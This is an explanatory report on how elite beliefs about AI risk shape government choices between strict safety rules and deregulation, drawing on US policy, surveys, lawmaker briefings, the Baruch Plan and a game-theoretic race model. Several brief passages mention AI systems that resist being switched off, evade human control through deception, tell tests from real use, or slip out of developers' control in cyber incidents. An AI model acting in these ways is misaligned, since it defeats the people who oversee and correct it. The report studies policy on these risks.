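# How elite opinion on AI risk affects whether governments choose strict safety rules or deregulation

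## What elite opinion is and what governments are choosing between

Elite opinion on AI risk is what people with unusual influence over policy believe about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. These people include heads of government, senior officials, legislators, advisers, company heads, leading scientists and large donors. Their beliefs matter because governments are still deciding how to treat frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A government can leave the companies that build these models alone, ask them to test for dangers, or forbid them to release a model without permission. Some of the people who shape that choice think advanced AI could kill a great many people, some think the worst outcome is that a rival country builds it first, and a fair number think both.

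In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts that hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By the end of October President Joe Biden had ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The obvious change between the two decisions was in who held power and whom they listened to. Danger alone does not explain the reversal, because the models had grown more capable in that time, which should have led to tighter rules.

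### Who belongs to the elite, and why their views can differ from the public's

Political scientists define "elite" loosely. Furnas and LaPira (2021), in *Political Elites Are More Supportive of Progressive Policies Than the Average Voter*, surveyed more than 3,500 political elites and public servants, and counted as elites people with significant authoritative roles in government as well as some people outside it. People outside government have more influence than usual on AI because a handful of companies build the frontier models, and their staff know what an unreleased model can do before any official does.

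Researchers have studied some of these groups much more than others. Surveys of the public and of AI experts are now routine, but *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identified only one earlier study of US policymakers' views on AI, which surveyed 690 local officials. Much of what passes for knowledge of elite opinion therefore comes from scientists' answers to questionnaires and company heads' public statements.

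*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents to choose between packages of AI rules and found strong public support for regulation, with a leaning towards safety over innovation and towards public authority over self-regulation by companies. Elite respondents differed systematically from everyone else, but the reason is unclear. They may differ because of traits such as age or schooling rather than the positions they hold. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer found in 2022 that elites and ordinary citizens hold similar foreign policy attitudes once such traits are accounted for. He also compared how the two groups reacted to the same experiments and found a significant difference in only 19 of 162 comparisons. That result survived many of the checks in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*.

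AI may be a harder case than foreign policy in general, because some members of this elite have a direct stake that ordinary voters don't. A company head's firm has to pay to comply with a testing rule, and a defence official is held responsible if China pulls ahead.

Better information does not produce agreement either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. The survey found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least worried. That could mean that reading the research alarms people, or that people who are already worried are more likely to read it. An elite education does not reliably bring more concern. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of US voters agreed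 with the extinction statement, compared with roughly 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey with the same wording. The polls are a year apart and the student sample was small, so the gap is only suggestive.

### Three beliefs about danger

"AI is dangerous" can mean at least three things, and they lead to different policies. Misuse risk is the danger that people use AI to do serious harm. Loss-of-control risk is the danger that AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can stop them. Rival dominance is the danger that another country gains a decisive advantage by getting the most powerful AI first.

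Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND distinguished between rival dominance, misuse and loss of control when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. His example of rival dominance was a cyber weapon so good that a first strike disables the enemy's ability to strike back. His example of misuse was a "malicious mentor" that walks a nonexpert through making a dangerous weapon. He described loss of control as involving a system whose goals would give it a reason to resist being switched off.

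People who fear misuse want to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands, through safeguards on the model or a head start for defenders, but they may be content for companies at home to build ever stronger models. People who fear loss of control worry about those companies too, because even a careful, friendly company could build a system that escapes. People who fear a rival usually want to speed up AI development at home and slow it abroad. Mitre gave a reason to doubt that strategy: in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology well has tended to matter more than inventing it first.

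The evidence for the first two beliefs also differs in kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, described criminals and state-linked attackers already using AI in their operations. It also found, from research published before December 2025, that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas and had become more likely to tell a test from real use. An official could therefore accept misuse risk based on past incidents, but had to trust a forecast to accept loss-of-control risk.

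Some people hold more than one of these beliefs. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, signed the extinction statement. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), both also say that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to the same paper. It is therefore hard to predict whether leaders want to restrain powerful AI just from knowing that they take it seriously.

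### The scale of strictness

Strictness is how far a rule limits developers. The table runs from the loosest step to the tightest.

| Step | What it demands of a developer | A real example |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing specific to AI | The January 2025 revocation of Biden's order, which removed the basis for its reporting duty |
| Voluntary testing | Cooperation, if the company agrees | The US AI Action Plan of July 2025, under which a federal centre evaluates frontier models "in partnership" with developers |
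| Disclosure duty | Reports on models and test results | Biden's order of October 2023 |
| Mandatory testing | Tests, whether or not the company wants them | The European Union's AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models |
| Licensing | Official clearance before launch | China's 2023 rules on public generative AI services, whose security assessment and filing come close to a licence |
| Ban | No use, or no development | The EU AI Act again, for a few uses such as social scoring |

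The steps are further apart than they look. Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) initially applied its reporting duty to any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The reporting section did not bar developers from releasing a model that did badly in these tests.

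There are also few governments on the upper steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI risk management as still largely voluntary, with a few governments starting to turn parts of it into law. The table's examples of licensing and bans concern public services and particular uses, and they do not stop a company from training a stronger model. In the United States, Trump's 2026 order on early government access to frontier models expressly ruled out authorising any mandatory licence, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

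A single position on this scale can't describe a whole government, because governments are often strict in one respect and lax in another. For example, the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced in the legal archive AGORA, directed agencies to find and repeal domestic rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. But it also called for strong export controls, which are legal limits on selling technology to other countries, and proposed location checks on advanced chips and new controls on parts for chip-making machines. It also proposed that federally funded scientific institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, with enforcement instead of voluntary promises. This is a fairly strict response to misuse risk, but it applies to laboratories and DNA suppliers rather than AI developers.

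The United States later became less strict abroad too, allowing Nvidia's H200 chips to be exported to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes this as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

### How an opinion becomes a rule

Opinion affects policy through four links. First, a leader believes something about AI. Second, the leader prefers a policy based on that belief. Third, people with access to the leader can change the belief or the preference. Fourth, institutions such as legislatures, courts and federal systems determine how much of the preferred policy takes effect. If any link fails, even a strongly held opinion may have no visible result.

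People can agree about AI's risks and still prefer different policies. Biden's order defined the models of concern as those that could help nonexperts make weapons of mass destruction, power cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The Action Plan likewise warned that frontier models may soon pose new national security risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The belief in misuse risk survived the change of president, but the preferred policy changed from mandatory reporting to testing by agreement.

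People with different beliefs can also back the same policy. The day after the plan came out, the White House published a collection of endorsements, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan*. Meta's Joel Kaplan praised the plan, citing a "fierce competition with China", and welcomed a regulatory environment that suited companies like his. Anthropic praised the plan's safety testing and asked for attention to catastrophic risks and for strong export controls. The White House picked these quotations to make the plan look good, so they don't show how many people in the industry disliked it.

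Access depends partly on who has a formal role in the process. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws gave his Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a post then held by the investor David Sacks, a consulting or drafting role in nearly every step. Institutions limit what such access can achieve. A president can't override state laws by decree, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb pointed out in *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2025). Only Congress can pass a federal law that displaces, or preempts, them.

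### US federal policy from 2023 to 2025

Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023. It combined a safety framing, which presents policy as preventing harm from the technology itself, with an insistence that the United States lead. It also covered issues well beyond frontier models, including workers' rights, discrimination and privacy.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025 through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and actions. In its opening, Trump criticised diversity programmes, open borders and climate policy, but gave no reason specific to AI. The revocation is weak evidence of what he thought about AI risk, because he was cancelling Biden's work on many subjects. *Executive Order 14179* (2025), issued three days later, is more informative. It made sustaining "global AI dominance" national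 policy and gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving it.

Congress considered blocking state AI regulation before that plan was ready. Republican leaders had put a ten-year moratorium on such regulation into the president's tax and spending bill, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it out, even though its supporters had some of the best access to government. Bloomberg Government reported in *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) that Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, supported the moratorium, and that it was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta.

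That result doesn't show that 99 senators feared advanced AI, because opponents of the moratorium had other concerns. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored the amendment, talked about robocalls, deepfakes and the safety of self-driving cars. She counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Many of them had an interest in keeping their states' powers whatever they thought of AI, and later versions of the moratorium also threatened their share of $42 billion in federal broadband money.

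The Action Plan followed on 23 July. It set goals but was not binding, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery noted in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*. However, Trump also signed three orders that day on infrastructure, AI exports and alleged bias in the models that the government buys. He presented the orders through a race framing, which treats AI policy as a contest that one country will win and others will lose. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, he said that America had started the AI race and "is going to win it."

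In November a draft order against state AI laws leaked, and Congress again failed to pass a moratorium on such laws, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed the final version, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December. He could not cancel the state laws himself, so he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones and withhold some broadband funds from the states that had passed them. He also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. The draft was to exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI, but the order did not name laws about catastrophic risks from frontier models as an exception.

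## Do officials who believe AI is dangerous favour stricter rules?

Officials who believe AI is dangerous usually think governments should regulate it. That belief is a weaker guide to their position when they have to choose between safety and speed, or decide whether to back a particular law. Some of the people most convinced of AI's power want their own country to build it as fast as possible.

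Much of the evidence consists of group totals for how many officials worry about AI and how many want rules, which can't show whether the worried officials are the ones who want rules. It therefore helps to compare groups that are similarly worried but differ in something else, such as party.

### Surveys of officials, their staff and scientists

Elected officials in US counties, cities and townships became both more worried about AI and more supportive of regulating it between 2022 and 2023. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed 524 of them in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and the share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. These results are consistent with worry driving support for rules.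 But ChatGPT also put AI in the news and on legislators' agendas, which could have raised support for regulation even if officials had not become more worried.

Support for regulation doesn't seem to depend only on worry about AI. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on most of AI's risks and benefits, yet 84% of Democrats wanted regulation in 2023, compared with 68% of Republicans. Presumably they disagreed more about government than about AI. But support within a party can also change quickly. Republican support rose 25 points from 43% in 2022, which is more than the 16-point gap that remained between the parties.

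These officials also had fairly ordinary dangers in mind. Large majorities expected more surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%), and the policy they supported most was stricter data privacy (80%). About half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Their answers are weak evidence of whether they would support licensing for frontier models.

State legislators looked similarly open to regulation at first. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 of them in December 2021 and heard back from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. The researchers found broad support in both parties, even for some of the more controversial kinds of regulation. Respondents probably cared more about AI than their colleagues did, but the researchers also checked the finding against AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois had passed.

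Jacobson and colleagues attribute the agreement mainly to "subsystem shopping" rather than to fear of AI. Sponsors of AI bills placed them in policy areas where the parties were not already fighting. A bill about algorithms in insurance pricing, for instance, provokes less partisan reaction than one about policing. Agreement later shrank as AI became linked to issues already associated with one party, lobbying became better organised, and proposals became more demanding, which could have happened even if legislators' views of AI's dangers stayed the same.

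Evidence on national politics is scarcer and of lower quality. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reported a poll of congressional aides by the service CNCT Capitol Pulse in which 86% said government rather than private industry should regulate AI, including 96% in Democratic offices and 77% in Republican ones. HillFaith gave no sample size, and aides could agree with the statement while wanting very light rules. In another poll by the same service, which the Institute for Family Studies reported in *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), 57% wanted a mixture of federal and state rules. Support for the mixture was almost identical in the two parties, and 37% backed the federal-only approach that President Trump was pushing, according to HillFaith.

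The aides had preferences about AI rules, but few expected a law. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in April 2026 only 11% of senior staff thought Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework before its term ended, while 43% expected it to pass protections for children online.

The most detailed recent survey, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), covered 111 American national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026, of whom 87% had served in the US government. The median respondent put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33%. Respondents were still divided on the balance between speed and safety, with 38% choosing "balanced", 32% leaning towards safety and 29% towards speed.

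Part of the explanation may be that "outside human control" can describe many different outcomes. Only 26% of respondents gave at least a one-in-ten chance to an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, so many of them must have had much less severe losses of control in mind. Respondents also worried about other dangers. When they were asked for the three greatest AI threats to the country, 72% included misuse by adversaries and 39% included people gradually ceding decisions to AI.

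The same people were much more willing to accept specific limits. 96% said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. Only 10% wanted developers to prioritise systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the frontier companies are trying to build. Of the 42 who answered the questions on cybersecurity, 93% favoured some regulatory standard, but they split three ways on what kind. Officials can evidently reject the slogan "safety over speed" and still support rules that would slow some developers down.

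The respondents were probably more worried about AI than a typical group would be. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited them through professional networks and referrals, and the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, supported the project. Even so, the respondents split almost evenly between speed and safety, and a more typical group would probably have leaned less towards safety. The analysis is descriptive, so it doesn't show whether the respondents who most feared loss of control were the ones who chose safety.

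AI researchers are a different kind of elite, because they influence policy mainly through what they tell officials. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers, conducted in June and July 2024, that asked for their single biggest worry. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), inappropriate use (10%) or misinformation (9%). Another 4% named alignment and control, which means keeping AI systems in line with human values and under human direction. Including them roughly doubles the share whose main worry is close to loss of control.

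That 3% is easy to misread, because a researcher can think extinction possible and alarming yet worry more about fraud this year. Surveys on the probability of catastrophe measure how likely researchers think it is rather than how they rank it among their concerns, and they make existential risk more prominent because they cover nothing else. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that their open question gives a truer picture of researchers' priorities. An official who consults a typical AI researcher, rather than a famous one, will probably hear about misuse first.

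### Perceived risk among citizens

Surveys of the general public can show whether the people who think AI is dangerous also favour stricter rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Those who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to agree that it requires regulation, even after adjusting for age, education, income and country. When choosing between proposals, respondents picked those aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. A proposal's aim affected their choices about four times as much as who would regulate or at what level. The preference for safety was stronger among people who found AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally.

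Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found a similar pattern in a nationally representative US survey from 2023. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support both soft measures, such as slowing AI development, and strong ones, such as banning advanced systems. So were people who trusted the government more, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions. Someone who fears AI may therefore still oppose a ban because they don't trust the state to enforce it. This could help explain the gap between Democratic and Republican officials who see similar risks.

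Studies conflict on whether political views predict support for AI regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that neither ideology nor trust in government was associated with support for regulation. But *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which used German survey data from 2023, found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought existing policy was adequate. The studies asked different questions in different countries, so both results could be right. A person can agree that AI "requires regulation" without supporting particular legal limits.

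None of this establishes what a leader will do. The seven-country study randomly assigned the features of each proposal, so it can show that a safety goal makes a proposal more popular. It did not randomly assign people's fears, so it can't show that fear of AI makes people support regulation. People who already like regulation may be more willing to call AI risky, or a general distrust of technology may cause both attitudes.

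Kertzer's comparisons of elites and citizens suggest that leaders may well think like everyone else. But unlike a survey respondent, a leader who chooses safety may have to answer to voters for a lost factory or to generals for a lost lead in AI. In the seven-country study, respondents with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did, though they more strongly favoured government authority over company authority. These respondents did not hold office, and the pressures of office could widen or close the gap in support for safety.

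Governments have adopted AI policies that their publics did not prefer. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (August 2025), from the University of Maryland research centre CISSM, reported that majorities in both parties supported five regulatory proposals then before Congress. The AI Action Plan had leaned against such rules weeks earlier. A poll in Perrigo's *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI* (2025) found that the British public also wanted far stricter AI rules than its government did.

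### What happened when ControlAI briefed lawmakers

A better test would be to tell lawmakers about the danger and see what they do. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has done something like this since December 2024. In a YouGov survey from June 2023, only 23% of British MPs felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), so many MPs presumably had no firm view for ControlAI to overturn.

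ControlAI writes to lawmakers it has no connection with and asks for a meeting. Its staff then brief them, online or in person, on the risk that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They ask the lawmakers to sign a public statement, and encourage those who sign to speak out and act in parliament. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* counted more than 110 British lawmakers as supporters. By 5 May 2026 the number had reached 125, with 93 in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to an appraisal co-written by lgonza (2026). About three full-time staff did this work.

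The appraisal put the conversion rate at about 48.5%, in line with the "1 in 2" that Andrea (2026) gave in ControlAI's own account. The rate covers only politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting, and leaves out anyone who signed by email. This is sensible because it doesn't credit the briefing with people who had already signed up.

A selection effect remains, because the lawmakers who agreed to a briefing were likely to be unusual to begin with. A lawmaker who accepts a meeting about human extinction from an unknown organisation is likely to be more curious or more worried than one who declines. About half of those who agreed to a briefing signed, but ControlAI says that it approached all British lawmakers, and the 125 signatories make up only about 8.9% of all parliamentarians by lgonza's count. The 8.9% figure is the better guide to opinion in parliament as a whole,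 but it understates how persuasive the argument was, because most lawmakers never heard it.

The number of signatures also doesn't measure how many lawmakers changed their minds. The appraisal mentions more than 160 meetings. If each had been with a different unconvinced lawmaker, a rate of 48.5% would yield roughly 78 signatures, leaving dozens that need another explanation. The appraisal attributes 5 to 10 of them to emails from constituents. Nobody measured lawmakers' beliefs before and after the briefings, and there was no comparison group. ControlAI could fix this fairly cheaply by briefing willing lawmakers in random order and comparing those already briefed with those still waiting.

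The appraisal is not independent. Its writers disclosed that they belong to the Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found and which collaborates with ControlAI, and that ControlAI could comment on the draft. They compared the campaign with eight others and judged it among the fastest. ControlAI won the support of more than 90 parliamentarians a year, while Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won 246 in about five and a half years, or about 45 a year. But the writers chose the comparison campaigns themselves, and the campaigns asked for different things.

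Signing the statement was also easier than voting for what ControlAI wants, which is a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence. The statement does not mention a prohibition. It says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". An MP from the governing party could sign it just to hold ministers to an existing commitment.

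Fewer MPs gave their support when the request was more specific. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment, while about 45 had signed the statement. The Commons had not considered the amendment when the appraisal came out. Sobel also introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence, but Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* noted that such bills very rarely become law because parliament gives them so little time.

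Legislators' signatures can still come before a law. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign persuaded 412 MPs to sign a motion for binding climate targets, and parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. But around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for that campaign, a coalition of more than 100 organisations supported it, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem. ControlAI has mostly won support from backbenchers, though it has also briefed the prime minister's office. Its work shows that a direct warning can get some legislators to take a public position, which most surveys can't show. It is still unknown whether those legislators would give up something important to act on that position.

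### How belief in AI's power leads to racing

Members of Congress disagree about whether to restrain AI development or race ahead. *What Washington Says About AGI* used one AI model to collect every member's public statements and another to score them. It identified 21 members who appeared to take AGI seriously. According to its short descriptions, seven of the 21 worried only or mainly about losing to China.

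Party made a large difference in this small group. Six of the ten Republicans fell into the China camp, compared with one of the eleven others, the Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin. The method is noisy, and it captures what politicians say rather than what they think or how they vote. The labels can also mislead, since Slotkin has introduced a bill to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for lethal force, domestic surveillance and nuclear weapons. They fit better for the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, whom the exercise classed as worried about safety. The two have together proposed a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026).

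Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He argued that AI would be a decisive strategic technology and that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually recognise this. He wanted a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity to keep the United States ahead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* pointed out that he started a hedge fund shortly afterwards, which now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests in energy companies, chips and data centres. He therefore has a financial interest in the expansion he argued for, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

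Aschenbrenner described control over systems much smarter than people as an unsolved problem. He argued that a comfortable American lead would leave time to solve it, while in a close race neither side could risk pausing when something went wrong. On this view, the fear of losing control is a reason to move faster. The argument depends on the leader using its lead to work on safety when the time comes, and on the rival not speeding up in response. If either condition fails, trying to build a lead brings the danger sooner.

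Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an "entente strategy" in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" the same year, crediting the idea to a draft from RAND. A group of democracies would scale up AI quickly while denying rivals the chips they need. They would then offer other countries a share of AI's economic benefits for joining, backed by superior military power if the offer failed. Amodei had signed the extinction statement, and his proposal is very strict towards rivals, but it leaves open how strict the democracies should be with their own companies.

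President Biden's officials adopted a version of this combination. In October 2022 they restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and a year later Biden required American developers to report on their largest models. Transformer traces the reasoning to three ideas that spread through Washington after ChatGPT appeared, namely that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance.

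Someone who holds all three ideas has reason to want both policies. If a few months' lead could decide who dominates, slowing the rival by controlling its chips is very valuable. And if a company at home might suddenly build such a system, the government needs to know beforehand. Reporting duties provided that warning without reducing the lead much, because they did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model. On this view, the domestic rule and the export rule were parts of one policy rather than a compromise between people who feared AI and people who feared China.

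Some of the officials behind the chip controls fit that description. The key work involved Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford, along with Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, according to WIRED reporting cited by Transformer. But Axios reported in January 2025 that its background conversations with Biden's senior team always came back to China, so China may have mattered more to them than the technology. The chip controls also came a month before ChatGPT, so the alarm about AGI that spread afterwards did not start them, though it could have helped to sustain and extend them. The Transformer article argues that the race story is overblown, and the main funder of its publisher also backed some of the organisations involved.

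Trump's team still saw AI as a race but defined winning differently. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong". If no sudden breakthrough is coming, there is less reason to cut off a rival's supply of chips and more reason to sell American technology everywhere, which is how David Sacks described winning. Doubts about AI's power therefore loosened export policy, which belief in its power had earlier tightened.

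### The Baruch Plan as a historical test

Believing that nuclear weapons were dangerous was not enough to make leaders show restraint in 1946. They had far less reason to doubt that danger than leaders have today to doubt the danger of AI, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the bomb did.

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of countries that broke the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. The Soviet Union replied five days later with a proposal to ban and destroy the weapons first.

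The two sides could not agree on whether inspection or disarmament should come first. The Americans would not disarm until they could check that nobody else was arming, and President Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" before then. The Soviet government would not open its territory to inspectors while only the United States had the bomb. The commission approved the American plan on 31 December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted.

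Meanwhile, governments kept developing nuclear weapons. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, had written in 1945 that the bomb made old ideas of war obsolete, but in January 1947 his government secretly decided to make one. The Soviet Union tested its first in 1949. Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, although the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers had recommended against it. The American stockpile grew from nine weapons in 1946 to about 31,000 in 1967.

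The failure of the Baruch Plan shows that leaders can agree a technology is dangerous and still race to build it, because each fears being the only one to stop. It is weaker evidence about whether a deal was possible, because historians dispute how sincerely either side wanted the plan. Some of the Americans who had worked on the original proposal thought Baruch's terms on the veto would make it fail. A more flexible offer might also have failed, since Stalin's bomb programme was already well under way.

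The same American leaders imposed extremely strict controls at home. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, gave the government ownership of the material for bombs and kept atomic secrets even from Britain, a wartime partner in the project. The government ran the weapons programme itself, so it could compete with other countries without deregulating. But private companies build frontier AI models, so rules that restrain them can seem to slow the country down.

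Some other differences between AI and the atomic bomb favour strict rules, and others don't. People who fear loss of control think an AI system could harm the country that built it, even if no rival ever catches up, whereas a bomb does nothing until someone decides to use it. That gives a leader a selfish reason for caution that Truman did not have. But no event has yet shown leaders this risk as plainly as Hiroshima showed them the danger of the bomb. Unlike the bomb, AI also makes a lot of money. Inspectors in 1946 would have looked for mines and enrichment plants. Large data centres are visible too, but a finished model can be copied and moved in a way that uranium can't.

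The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did later limit nuclear weapons, banning most kinds of nuclear test in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to war. Many experts expect AI to follow a similar course. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* reports that more than 70% of the foreign policy experts polled by the Council on Foreign Relations thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change, and only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep pace with the technology. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that US lawmakers in both parties were floating new proposals in September 2026, after several cyber incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

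### Which belief leads to which rule

Fear of misuse tends to produce narrow rules that let development continue, such as tests for dangerous abilities, reports to the government and safeguards for particular technologies. Misuse is also the easiest danger for officials to agree on. National security practitioners rank it as their top concern, many AI researchers name it first, and the Biden and Trump administrations both acted on it. People who also want to beat China can usually accept these narrow rules.

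Fear of losing control of AI leads to the strictest proposals, including emergency shutdown powers and bans on superintelligence. None of these has been adopted in the cases covered here, and most of their backers are backbenchers. The same fear can also lead people to support racing to develop AI first, as it did Aschenbrenner, if they believe that only a country with a lead can take the time to be careful.

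Fear of a rival gives leaders a reason to keep rules loose at home. It also gives them a reason to restrict chip exports, but only while they think the decisive AI system is near, since the case for withholding chips is weaker otherwise. When a leader has several of these fears, much depends on which one they consider worst. Nancy Mace, a Republican congresswoman who takes AGI seriously, has said that if America falls behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison." A leader who shares that view can accept every warning about AI and still vote against a rule that might slow it down.

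## Why a government that believes in the danger may still deregulate

If a government expects a less careful rival to build dangerous AI anyway, it may conclude that caution would lose it the lead and prevent little harm. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this reasoning holds and which beliefs would have to change for it to fail.

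### A race in which teams cut corners

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, which is assumed to transform the world. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions hold a team back. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds instead of causing a disaster.

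A team's payoff is 1 if it builds AI safely, 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds AI safely. Armstrong and colleagues called *e* enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

They then looked for the equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. A team that trims its precautions wins slightly more often, and the more it dislikes its rivals, the more it values those extra wins. It also raises the chance of disaster, but only in races that it would have won anyway. With five teams instead of two, each expects to win less often, so it has less to lose by being careless.

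The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ set to 2. At that value, skill can add up to 2 points to a team's score, twice as much as the team gains by dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
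| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival then has to cut precautions to stay ahead. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and they rarely win if skill matters much. Both this result and the one about the number of teams have exceptions. Knowing each other's capabilities can make the race safer if enmity between teams is low and skill matters little. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then more likely to be strong enough not to cut precautions.

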